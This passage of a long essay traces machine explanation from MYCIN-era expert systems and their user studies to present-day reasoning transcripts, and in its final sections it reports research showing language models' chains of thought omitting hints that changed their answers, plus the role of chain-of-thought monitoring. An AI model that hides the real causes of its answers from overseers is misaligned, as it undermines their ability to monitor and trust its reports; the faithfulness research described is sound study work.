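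The same book describes a double bind that involved no expert system. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the managers of another plant ordered workers to follow all written procedures exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, so a worker could go wrong by breaking them or by obeying them. Larry Hirschhorn, who studied the plant, found that workers had developed a covert system of "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". The workers could read every step of their instructions but lacked the authority to depart from a step that did not fit, and a clearer printout would not have given them that authority.

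Expert systems provided some evidence too. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used one for troubleshooting. In the arrangement at issue, the program runs a question-and-answer session and the person supplies the data. The person may also think about the problem, but that thinking has no effect on the session. Woods and colleagues report that this arrangement proved very brittle when complications arose, by which they mean that it copes badly with new situations, special conditions, and errors, whether the person makes them in following instructions or the program contains them. The result counts against giving the machine control of the session, though it does not show how much a better explanation would have helped.

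### Why a better explanation is not enough

Even if designers repaired every fault Clancey found in rule traces, the explanation would still come after the machine had framed the problem, chosen the questions and reached an answer. A physician might learn from a good justification that a rule does not fit the patient, but could then only reject the answer and start again alone.

Woods quotes an example from the design of integrated circuits. A program lays out a circuit and leaves five wires unconnected for the engineer to fix. The engineer does not know why the program put the parts where it did, or why it could not place the last wires, and so has to rethink the whole problem. Reasons for each placement would save some of that work, but the engineer would save more by taking part earlier in the layout.

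Filtering also takes skill. Woods found that very little was known about how well people can tell a machine's right answers from its wrong ones, or how this varies with their expertise and with the type and depth of the explanation. An experienced user might notice that an answer looks odd for the type of problem, or remember that the machine usually fails in such cases. But people keep up a skill by practising it, and someone who only enters data and approves answers gets little practice. Builders of expert systems relied heavily on specialists to catch the program's mistakes during development. After delivery, this task fell to users, who might know much less.

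Users could protect themselves by solving each problem independently and comparing answers. Woods likens this to redundancy in engineering, where two components do the same job in case one fails. He contrasts it with a diverse design, in which the person and the machine contribute different things, and leaves open which is more reliable. Comparing answers saves no labour and does not remove the double bind, because the user still has to choose when the two answers disagree.

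Explanations can still be useful. Woods and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman in which people assembled an electrical circuit from written instructions. They made more errors when the instructions only listed the steps than when the instructions also related the steps to the device's structure and function. This is good evidence for Clancey's complaint about bare lists of rules. But the people in the experiment were building the circuit themselves, so they could use what they understood at every step, whereas a person who filters a machine's solutions can use it only to accept or reject them.

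Some users might not get even a rule trace. Woods had seen developers of commercial systems worry that a series of traces could reveal enough to help competitors develop or market comparable systems. Some developers of diagnostic systems also dismissed efforts at good explanation because they feared that users would become more skilled at diagnosis, then leave and compete with the company. Woods gives no names or numbers, so it is unclear how common these worries were. They do make sense for a faithful trace, which printed the rules that made the product work.

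### Machine output as evidence

In Woods's alternative, the human problem solver is in charge, and the machine is more like a member of staff. The user weighs its output as evidence, or testimony, along with everything else when making a decision.

This idea came partly from mathematical models that Woods had developed with Robert Sorkin, in which a person checks an automated monitor's alarms against the underlying data. Together, the person and monitor can do much better or much worse than the monitor alone, depending mainly on how readily the monitor raises an alarm, how busy the person is, and how the person divides attention. The alarm's value as evidence also falls quickly if the monitor, even a sensitive one, is biased towards or against some event. For example, an alarm that rings at the slightest sign of trouble will catch most real faults, but the person learns little from hearing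 it.

Woods also drew on studies of people advising other people. Alty and Coombs had observed advisory sessions for computer users at a university. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser was in control, asked for specific facts, thought the matter over and announced a solution, with little explanation of how they had reached it. This usually solved the immediate problem, but often not the one that had brought the user there. In the better sessions, the adviser and user shared control and used the facts to work out what the problem was. Woods found the bad advisers strikingly similar to the hypothetical consultant.

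Woods concluded that a good adviser must be able to answer questions such as what would happen if the user did x, whether x has side effects, how x and y interact, and what has to be in place before x can work. A rule trace records how the program reached its own answer, so it is of little use for these questions about what the user is about to do. Woods saw two ways to build a system that could help. The machine could criticise the user's plan, for example by warning that a prerequisite was missing, or it could display the problem graphically so that the user could see the relevant relationships directly.

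Either way, designers would first have to find out what goes wrong when people do the work now. Woods had studied operators who fixed on one explanation for a fault and stopped considering others. A machine that presents its own solution could narrow their search even further.

*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of this field, describes a later case in which people and machines did better together than either did alone. Chemists working alone were right about 66 percent of the time, and the machines alone about 72 percent. When the chemists' intuition guided the machines' data gathering, accuracy rose to about 76 percent. This reverses the roles in a MYCIN consultation. The gain over the machines alone was only about four points, but it came from adding chemists who were less accurate than the machines.

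The alternative depends on users who know something about the subject. Woods held that designers are almost always wrong to assume an incompetent user, and that people and machines usually have partial, overlapping expertise. This is convincing for physicians, technicians and control-room operators, but less so for someone who knows nothing about the subject and may have little to weigh the machine's answer against.

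### Persuading and informing

Whatever the arrangement, users will sometimes have to judge a machine's answer, and designers will want to know if an explanation helps them do so. Woods suggests in a footnote measuring this with signal detection theory, which separates two easily confused things, sensitivity and the response criterion. Sensitivity is the person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the person needs before accepting an answer.

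The standard model assumes that each answer gives the user an impression of how sound it is. Right answers tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like two bell curves of equal width placed partly on top of each other. The user accepts any answer whose impression is above some threshold. Let H be the share of right answers that the user accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. F is therefore a direct measure of overreliance. Then:

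d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it is 0 for a user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting answers.

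The following numbers are invented. They compare the same user without an explanation and with two different kinds.

| Condition | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Persuasive explanation | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.79 | −0.45 |
| Informative explanation | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 |

With the persuasive explanation, the user accepts a larger share of right answers (H) but also of wrong ones (F). Sensitivity (d′) barely moves, from 0.78 to 0.79, while the criterion (c) falls from −0.14 to −0.45, so the user accepts answers more readily but is hardly better at telling right from wrong. With the informative explanation, H rises by the same amount but F falls, so d′ rises sharply and c hardly changes.

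A simple count of correct judgements can hide this difference. Suppose the machine gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Without an explanation, the user accepts 56 of the right answers and rejects 12 of the wrong ones, for 68 correct judgements. With the persuasive explanation, the total is about 74. It rises because the user accepts more answers and most of them are right, though the user is no better at telling right answers from wrong. If only half the machine's answers were right, the same explanation would lower the total from 65 to 64.

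Persuasion can therefore be beneficial. In the case with 80 right answers, it leads the user to accept 8 more right answers and 2.4 more wrong ones. This is a net benefit unless accepting a wrong answer does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as may well be true for a drug that could injure a patient. Where there is a net benefit, a one-line notice that the machine is right 80 percent of the time might achieve the same thing without any explanation.

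The example also shows how a person and a machine together can do worse than the machine alone, as Woods warned. The user without an explanation rejects 36 answers, 24 of which are right. To match the machine's 80 correct answers, the user would have to solve 24 of the 36 rejected problems without help.

To measure d′, the experimenter has to know which answers are right and include enough wrong ones. In a test of 25 answers from a machine that is right 80 percent of the time, F is calculated from only five answers, so a single changed judgement moves it by 0.2. The same requirements apply to modern experiments on whether reasoning transcripts make people accept answers. An acceptance rate alone can mislead. In the invented example, the user accepts 64 of the 100 answers without an explanation, 70 with the informative one and about 74 with the persuasive one, so a developer who wanted acceptance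 would choose the persuasive explanation, which taught the user almost nothing.

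## Adding strategy, justification and dialogue, 1981 to 2006

Several groups were already adding the missing knowledge to their programs when Woods described the user as a filter. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) reviews their work and compares the resulting explanations using the example of a car whose engine has died because of a clogged fuel filter. A rule-trace explanation is that the driver reported spluttering, and a spluttering engine may mean a faulty filter. A strategic explanation is that the engine has three subsystems, and the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there. A justification is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. A driver who doubts the diagnosis would probably get most from the justification, because it suggests something to check.

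A programmer could type such sentences in and have the program display them at the right moment. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), calls this canned text and gives two main reasons against it. People can change the program without changing the text, so nothing guarantees that the two agree. The programmer also has to foresee every question, which is nearly impossible in a large system. The paragraphs that Clancey attached to MYCIN's rules by hand had both weaknesses. It was harder to make a program state its strategy or justification from knowledge it had actually used.

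### NEOMYCIN's separate plan

MYCIN's plan existed only as a pattern in the order of its rules and conditions. For NEOMYCIN, Clancey's group wrote the plan out. Southwick describes it as a set of tasks, the goals and subgoals of a diagnosis, and metarules, the methods for carrying out each task. The metarules were general, and the medical facts were stored separately. An invented example of a metarule is "if the current hypothesis has more specific forms that the program has not yet considered, consider them next." For a patient with suspected meningitis, the program would look up the forms of meningitis and start on those. The same metarule could guide the diagnosis of a car if the facts about infections were replaced with facts about engines.

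NEOMYCIN's tasks were nested, so it always had a list of its current goals and could report the one behind its latest question. In one example, the user asks why it matters whether a patient named Mary has been in hospital recently. Where MYCIN would have printed a rule, NEOMYCIN prints that it is trying to round out the diagnostic information by looking into her past medical history. Like Beckett's advice to his student, the reply mentions no organism and would be useful with the next patient. It was also about as faithful as a MYCIN trace, since the program did run on the plan it reported. A companion program, GUIDON-WATCH, drew the tasks as a tree on the screen and listed the current goals beside it, so that a student could follow the plan as it ran.

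The benefit to a physician is less obvious. The reply about Mary explains why the program is asking about her history at that point, but it does not connect a hospital stay with any disease, and a program can follow an excellent plan and still reach a wrong answer. A stated plan is most useful for noticing omissions. If the program says it is reviewing the patient's history but never asks about travel, a physician may wonder whether it has left out the infections that travellers catch.

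Southwick had built a simpler strategic explanation himself, for a program that decided whether people were entitled to welfare benefits. He thought that seemingly unrelated questions often overwhelmed users, so his program announced its topics as it went. For example, it would state that it was trying to show that John was unemployed, ask two questions, and report that it had succeeded. Then it would turn to John's eligibility for benefit and list the two ways of establishing it. The user ended the session with the program's opinion and a description of how the program had reached it. This required little more than dividing the rules into topics, although someone had to choose topics that made sense to the user.

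### Deriving a program from its reasons

Swartout's program, XPLAIN, addressed justification. He was working at MIT on the Digitalis Advisor, which recommended doses of digitalis, a family of heart drugs. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is only slightly smaller than a poisonous one. The Advisor lowered the dose for patients who were likely to be unusually sensitive.

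An early version generated explanations by translating its code into English, much as MYCIN did. After checking a patient for myxedema, a thyroid condition, it printed that it had added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions", removed it from the "degradable conditions", set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added myxedema to the reasons for reduction. Every step was accurate, but most were bookkeeping, and a physician had to infer from the 0.67 that the dose was going down.

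In the spring of 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and ask their questions aloud, and he answered them himself. Some asked how the program had calculated a figure, and others asked why an action was reasonable. One asked why the dose should be lowered temporarily, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program's own questions also caused some confusion. One user did not know whether "stable" kidney function included kidneys that were working badly but no worse than before. Swartout did not analyse the recordings formally, so they show what kinds of question came up but not how common each was.

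The code contained only the information needed to answer the questions about method. The programmer had the reasons for an action in mind when writing the code, but the program ran correctly without them. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

His solution was to have a computer write the Digitalis Advisor and record the reason for each part. The component that did this, called the Writer, used two bodies of knowledge. The domain model held facts about causes. For instance, low potassium in the blood, high calcium and too much digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The domain principles were general instructions for acting on such facts. Swartout compares the domain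 model to what medical students learn in class in their first two years, and the principles to what they learn on the wards in the next two.

Each principle had three parts. In the one that matters here, they were roughly as follows:

- Goal: anticipate poisoning by the drug.
- Domain rationale: look for any finding that causes a dangerous change which the drug also causes.
- Prototype method: if the patient has that finding, reduce the dose, and otherwise maintain it.

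The Writer began with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning. It searched the domain model for facts that fitted the rationale and found low potassium and high calcium. For each finding, it copied the method, replacing the general terms with that finding and the word "digitalis". It then kept dividing goals until it reached operations simple enough to need no explanation, such as multiplication. Those operations made up the finished program. The tree of goals above them, which Swartout calls the refinement structure, was saved.

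In the sample session, the program asks for the patient's potassium level and the physician types "why?". To answer, XPLAIN finds the goal above the current step, then the principle that put the step into the program. It fills in the principle's rationale with the facts that matched and adds the method. XPLAIN replies that the program is anticipating digitalis poisoning. Low potassium and extra digitalis disturb the heart's pacing in the same way, which may lead to fibrillation, so the program lowers the dose if it finds low potassium. When the physician asks the same question about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter reply that points out the similarity to potassium, because it keeps track of what it has already explained.

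This partly closes the gap between justification and faithfulness in Clancey's examples. Unlike chelation in the tetracycline rule, the facts about potassium helped to shape the program, since the Writer would not have added the potassium check without them. The justification is therefore a true account of how the program came to contain the step, even though the finished program runs without using it.

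The reply explains why the dose was lowered, but not why it was lowered by that amount. In the early version of the Advisor, high calcium multiplied the dose by 0.75 and myxedema by 0.67. Swartout notes that when a patient has several such conditions, the correct course is to make the reductions one after the other. A patient with both conditions would therefore get about half the usual dose (0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.50). A physician worried about giving too little of the drug to a failing heart would want to know why half was right, which the causal account of pacing cannot explain.

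Swartout credits the improvement to the stored reasons rather than to better English, since XPLAIN's routines for producing sentences differed little from the old ones. This approach required the labour of writing out the facts and principles in a form the Writer could use. He had first planned to build the record by hand because he feared that automatic programming was too hard, but he found that once the knowledge was explicit enough to explain the program, having the computer write it was not much harder. Even so, XPLAIN rewrote only the major portions of a single adviser.

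Swartout hoped that explanations would help users notice when a program was being pushed beyond its expertise. XPLAIN's reply might well do that, because a physician who is about to correct the patient's potassium can see that one reason for the smaller dose will soon disappear. But a justification is only as accurate as the model behind it. If someone had entered a false causal link, the Writer would have built a faulty check, and XPLAIN would have explained it just as fluently.

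### Fitting the causes to the listener

Causal chains raise the same problem of detail that Clancey met with tetracycline, since a chain that suits a specialist may overwhelm a student. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that selected which parts of a chain to mention. Whoever entered a concept gave it one number for complexity and another for importance. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program then mentioned the concepts whose complexity lay between the user's rating and two points above it. A request for more detail raised the upper limit by two points. The program always included the two ends of the chain and any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's rating.

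Their example is a simplified account of how an overactive parathyroid gland leads to kidney stones. The table lists the main links from first cause to final effect and shows which ones a user would see.

| Link in the chain | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid gland | shown | shown | shown |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a chemical messenger in cells) | – | – | – |
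| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | – | – | shown |
| Breakdown of bone | – | shown | shown |
| High calcium in the blood | shown | shown | shown |
| High calcium in the urine | – | shown | shown |
| Kidney stones | shown | shown | shown |

High blood calcium has a complexity of only 3, which would be too elementary for a user at level 6, but it appears anyway because its importance is 8. Cyclic AMP, with a complexity of 9, appears only when a user at level 7 asks how the gland breaks down bone. Adjusting the explanation to the user in this way is much closer to what a teacher does than Davis's method, which shortened MYCIN's chains by skipping nearly certain rules, whatever the reader knew. However, the shortened chains in the sample dialogues carry no certainty factors, so a reader looking for the weakest link no longer has the help that Davis's measure gave.

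Wallis and Shortliffe also distinguished rules that reason from cause to effect from rules that reason from effect to cause. In one dialogue, the user asks why bilirubin (a substance left over when blood cells break down) in the fluid around a fetus implies that the fetus's red blood cells are being destroyed. The program first explains that the destruction releases bilirubin into the fetus's blood, from which it passes into the fluid. It then warns that inferring the destruction from the bilirubin is less certain, because the mother's blood may have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier needle test and produced the same result.

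Suppose fetal blood disease and contamination by the mother's blood are equally common and never occur together, and that each always raises bilirubin and nothing else does. Then a raised level means only a 50 percent chance of disease, even though the disease always raises it. Real figures like these were usually unavailable, so Wallis and Shortliffe preferred to ask an expert how strongly the effect indicated the cause.

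This explanation may be the best suited to catching a wrong answer of all those these programs produced. It lists other causes, and a physician can find out whether the woman has had an earlier needle test. A chain that runs only from the supposed cause to the observed effect gives the physician no other cause to check, however well its level of detail suits the reader.

The prototype had other limits. It accepted only input in a fixed format, which the published dialogues show in tidied form. It used a single number to represent everything a user knew, though the paper suggests that a better version would keep separate ratings for different topics and correct them during the conversation. It also relied on users to judge their own expertise before seeing the explanation.

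### A second answer to "Huh?"

People who explain things to each other can watch whether the listener follows, so they do not need a rating in advance. Johnson and Johnson (1992), in *Explanation Facilities and Interactive Systems*, observed novices carrying out tasks with an expert's help and also questioned people about how they explain. The explainer first tried to find out what the other person knew, then filled the gaps, and stopped when satisfied that the other person understood or when one of them lost interest. Only 17 percent of the explanations concerned causal mechanisms, and these came mostly at the end of a task, when people wanted reasons for what had happened. Much of the rest were plain facts. Justification may therefore be the most valuable part of an explanation at some moments and irrelevant at others.

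A program that prints a template cannot adjust in this way, because it keeps no record of what it was trying to get across. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, describe a system that does keep one. It was part of Explainable Expert Systems, a project at the University of Southern California that carried XPLAIN's ideas further. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, sets out how an answer comes about:

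1. The system starts from a goal for the conversation, such as that the user should know what a certain term means.
2. It searches a library of strategies for one that can achieve this goal. Each strategy lists its intended effect, the conditions for using it, one essential part, and any supporting parts.
3. It turns these parts into smaller goals and repeats the search until it reaches simple acts such as informing, recommending or asking. A separate program puts the acts into English.
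4. It stores the whole plan, with the assumptions it made about the user and the other strategies it could have tried.
5. When the user replies, it consults the stored plan to work out what the reply refers to and what to try next.

The demonstration program gave advice on improving Lisp code. In the published session, the user wants code that is easier to maintain, and the adviser recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF. When the user asks why, the adviser replies that it is trying to make the code more maintainable and that this replacement does so. The user then types "Why?" again. MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal and explained why the code should be maintainable. This adviser instead treats the question as being about its last statement, as most people would, and explains that SETF is the more general command. SETQ can assign a value only to a simple variable, whereas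 SETF can assign one to any "generalized variable".

The user asks what a generalized variable is, and the adviser defines it as a storage location that any accessor function (a command that fetches a stored item) can name. The user does not understand and types "Huh?". The adviser's stored plan records that the goal was to convey a concept and that the method was a definition. The adviser therefore switches to examples, giving the CAR and CDR of a cons, which are the two halves of Lisp's basic pair. A user who did not know what a cons was could still have been confused.

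The exchange is a practical response to the criticism that explanations do not fit the listener. The system can start with a rough guess about what the user knows, because the user can signal that the guess was wrong. The user also does not have to work out what to ask, which is hard when they have not understood something.

The plans also show that the designers saw explanation as a way to persuade the user. When the user first asks why, the system adopts a goal labelled PERSUADED, which is for the user to be willing to make the change. It then looks for purposes that the change serves and the user shares. In the sample session it finds six candidates, ranging from very specific purposes to the general goal of improving the program, and picks maintainability because it is the most specific one the user is known to hold. Good advisers and good salesmen would both choose their reasons this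 way.

The rationale may have been useful even to users it did not persuade. Paris concedes that some readers will not believe that SETF makes a program easier to maintain, and argues that the rationale is critical in that case. This is a good argument, because a programmer who thinks the more general command makes code harder to follow can see which step to reject. With only the recommendation, the programmer could have questioned nothing but the adviser's authority.

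In the sample session, the user's questions change the explanation but not the recommendation. ATTENDING, a program Southwick describes, came closer to the division of work that Woods wanted. The anaesthetist proposed a plan for the patient, and the program discussed the plan's good points and risks and compared it with alternatives. Other designers built the explanation separately from the program's reasoning. This let them arrange the explanation for the reader, but it no longer recorded what the program had done.

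### Toulmin's model and the auditors

Researchers tested these ideas much less often than they proposed them. Johnson and Johnson found very few studies that had evaluated the resulting explanations at all, and thought claims of improvement without such evidence should count as "vacuous". Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, sorted the possible effects into four groups: whether people use explanations, what they learn from them, how they perceive the system, and how they make judgements. The paper begins by observing that, since MYCIN, people had taken the need for explanations for granted without any theory of why users would want them.

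One candidate for a theory came from the study of argument. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had proposed that everyday arguments have more parts than the premises and conclusion of formal logic. The tetracycline rule can illustrate the main ones:

- Claim, the conclusion to be accepted: this patient should not get tetracycline.
- Data, the facts it rests on: the patient is six years old.
- Warrant, the general step from data to claim: patients under 8 should not get tetracycline.
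- Backing, the grounds for trusting the warrant: the drug binds to growing bones and discolours the teeth.

Someone who doubts a claim can ask what facts it is based on, how those facts support it, and why anyone should believe the connection. A rule trace can answer only the first two questions. Justification answers the third by supplying the backing. Strategy has no obvious place in Toulmin's model because it concerns the order of an investigation, not the support for its conclusion. This is a reason to expect justification to change more minds than strategy does. Toulmin also included rebuttals, which are circumstances in which the warrant doesn't apply, such as the lack of any other suitable drug. People who know only the warrant are unlikely to think of a rebuttal, but the backing may suggest one.

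Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, based an experiment on this model. They simulated an expert system that made auditing diagnoses, and had 20 practising auditors evaluate its conclusions in a laboratory. The system offered trace, justification and strategy explanations, and they measured how these changed the auditors' beliefs about the conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification was the most effective type.

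This is what Toulmin's model would predict, and it agrees with Clancey's diagnosis of what the rule traces lacked. Using working auditors as participants was useful, but there were only 20 of them. The larger problem is that the experiment measured acceptance, which both information and persuasion can raise.

Ye and Johnson expect their findings to extend to other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences, and are hard to check. Medicine often fits that description. Users in such fields have the most to gain from a good justification because they cannot look up the answer. For the same reason, neither they nor an experimenter can easily tell whether a change in their beliefs was an improvement.

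### Adherence and the effort of looking

Everett (1994) reported a larger experiment in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*. It had 260 students use a simulated expert system to match products with manufacturing processes, and varied the content and presentation of the system's explanations. Facts helped to clarify, traces helped users to duplicate the reasoning, and justifications helped them to ratify the result. The presence of justifications influenced most of the students' opinions of the system.

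Justifications even influenced participants' ratings of how easy the system was to use, although they did not make it any easier or harder to use. Everett takes the breadth of the effect as a sign that acceptance of an expert system may depend on justification. But if justifications improve the ratings of features they don't affect, some of their effect must be general goodwill towards the system, which would also make users more willing to accept wrong answers.

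Everett also compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that users had to request, and the difference suggested that even a single keystroke might affect whether someone looked at an explanation. Davis's users had likewise seldom bothered to add a number to WHY. Gregor and Benbasat's review of the research, *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), also found that people do not use explanations that take too much effort to get. It recommends making explanations specific to the case and showing them automatically, or putting them behind a hypertext link where automatic display would be too obtrusive. According to the review, people want explanations when something looks anomalous, when they are trying to learn, or when they lack knowledge they need to help solve the problem.

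The review is also the best evidence that explanations had benefits beyond pleasing users. Gregor and Benbasat conclude that suitably designed explanations had improved performance and learning, as well as opinions of the system. The improvement in learning is a real benefit, especially for the students Clancey had in mind, but the improvement in performance is harder to interpret. If a system is usually right, users can perform better just because an explanation persuades them to follow its advice. Gregor and Benbasat also predict that explanations that follow Toulmin's model will lead to greater trust, agreement, satisfaction and acceptance.

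Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, overcame some limitations of earlier studies. They recruited 146 insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners or managers and 82 senior or junior staff. The participants worked on a complex judgement with a fully functioning system, whereas earlier studies had generally used simulations. While users entered data, the system offered general explanations of how the pieces of information were related, which the researchers call feedforward explanations. After making its recommendation, it offered feedback explanations of how it had reached that recommendation. Users could also look up definitions.

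The less experienced staff used more feedforward explanations and more basic factual material, while the partners and managers used more feedback explanations and more material about procedure. This supports the complaint that rule traces were the same for everyone, and it suggests that the timing of an explanation matters as well as its content. A novice may need to know what a term means before answering the system's question, so an explanation that comes with the recommendation is too late.

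Users were more likely to follow the recommendation when explanations were available. Among the experienced professionals, those who used more feedback explanations followed it more closely. The explanations may have convinced them, or people already inclined to agree may have opened more explanations to confirm their view. Either way, the users best equipped to find fault with the system agreed with it more when they read more about its reasoning. That is a good result if the recommendations were sound, but measuring how closely users followed them cannot show whether users relied on the system too much.

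In 1991, Southwick had proposed the better test of whether an explanation enables users to act on a conclusion or refute it. He wrote that an explanation can make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review covering this research, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) likewise urge experimenters to evaluate how well the person and the machine perform together. They favour tasks such as finding a bug or predicting the system's decision, in which users will not score well just because they feel reassured.

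Such a test could have used XPLAIN. An experimenter could have altered one causal link in its domain model and used the Writer to produce a faulty adviser, with a fluent justification for the fault. Physicians would have judged recommendations from both versions, some with the justifications and some without. If the justifications had helped them reject the faulty advice while accepting the sound advice, the case for Swartout's remedy would have been strong. The main results from the auditors, students and insolvency professionals concern belief, opinion and adherence, so they do not show whether justifications help people tell faulty advice from sound advice.

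## How reasoning transcripts reached users, and whether they record what produced the answer, 2022 to 2026

XPLAIN and NEOMYCIN could report their reasons because people had written those reasons into the programs, but nobody writes down a language model's reasons in advance. The step-by-step text that users of AI assistants now read began as a way to make the models' answers more accurate.

### From prompt to product

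In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models do better on multi-step problems if they write out intermediate steps before answering. Users had to ask for the steps, for instance by adding "think step by step" to a question. Writing out the steps likely helps in part because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A long sequence of dependent steps can exceed that amount, but once the model has written down a partial result, later tokens can build on it.

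OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that wrote such steps without being asked. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the kinds of attempt that score well become more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt each, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent. OpenAI reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach when the current one wasn't working.

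When the score depends on the answer, this kind of training favours text that leads to right answers, whether or not the text accurately describes how the model reached them or makes sense to a reader. MYCIN's printouts began as a debugging command, so this was the second time people were given an explanation that engineers had built for another purpose.

Users of o1 saw only a model-written summary of its chain of thought. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the DeepSeek-R1 model itself, and anyone could read all the text it produced before its answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to the Amazon Web Services page *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

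### What the leading assistants show in late 2026

By late 2026, at least the largest American companies offered summaries of their models' reasoning rather than the raw text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, its documentation for developers, states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return no reasoning text by default, and a developer who changes the setting gets a summary written by a different model. OpenAI likewise tells developers that it does not expose the raw text of its reasoning models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and sends a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for the Gemini 3.5 models, which return the final output by default and "thought summaries" as an option.

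These rules are for developers, and whoever builds a product on the model decides what its users see. Some users do not realise that they are reading a summary. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening a coding assistant's log files to inspect its reasoning, finding only an encrypted string, and then learning from the documentation that even the readable version was a summary. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the main exception, because people who run them can still read all of the reasoning.

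The companies' own examples show how much summaries differ in usefulness. In OpenAI's sample, the question is what the capital of France is. The summary calls the question straightforward, considers adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known, and settles on a brief answer. None of this would help someone who doubted that the capital was Paris. Anthropic's sample asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and its summary consists of three divisions and a result:

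- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the answer is 21

A reader who knows the method can check every line equally well whether or not those lines led the model to 21.

### The reasons for hiding the text

OpenAI gave several reasons in 2024 for hiding o1's chain of thought. It wanted to read the text for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. OpenAI said this would work only if the model could express its thoughts "in unaltered form", so it could not train the text to follow its policies or to please users, and it did not want to show users the unpolished result. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

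In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, software developer Simon Willison took OpenAI's phrase "competitive advantage" to mean that it didn't want rivals training models on its reasoning text. He called the loss of detail about how a model had handled a prompt a big step backwards. Woods had heard the same commercial worry from developers of expert systems in 1985, but OpenAI stated it in its own announcement.

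OpenAI's service removes stored reasoning from a conversation if a developer switches to another family of models or to a different organisation. In its current documentation, OpenAI describes this as one of its "safeguards against distillation", which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic's stated reason for summaries is "preventing misuse", and its recent models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning as part of the answer.

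The competitive reason is believable, since text that helps one model reach right answers can help train another. But it is not evidence that the text is a good explanation, because text can be useful to a rival as training material without helping a user judge the answer.

OpenAI's monitoring argument implies that showing users the raw text would give the company a reason to make it polite and reassuring, which might make it a worse record. Hiding the text removes some of that pressure. But users then read a summary written for display, and the argument gives no reason to think the summary is free of the same pressure.

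### Missing reasons and missing causes

MYCIN's traces left out strategy and justification, but they included every cause of the conclusion. If a patient's age had counted towards a diagnosis, a rule that mentioned age had fired, and a physician could find it by typing HOW enough times.

A transcript can be unfaithful in two ways that a rule trace could not. It can omit something that influenced the answer, or it can present steps as the route to the answer when they had no part in producing it. After an omission, the stated steps may still be true and may still have contributed to the answer. If the stated steps played no part, a reader can't learn from them what the model relied on.

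Most of the well-known experiments concern omission, because it is easier to detect. An experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say C, then repeats the question with a hint that points to A. If the model now answers A, the hint probably caused the change, and the experimenter checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Comparing the two runs provides evidence that the second chain of thought alone could not.

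Miles Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes two of their manipulations: suggesting a wrong answer and reordering the options. Both could change models' answers without a corresponding change in the reasons they gave. These models produced their steps because a prompt asked for them, so models trained to reason might still do better.

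### How often models disclose a hint

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models in May 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the experiment. The questions came from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA, and the hints took six forms, all pointing to wrong options. One was that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer. In another, the user offered an opinion but asked what the model thought. A third was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the "correct" answer.

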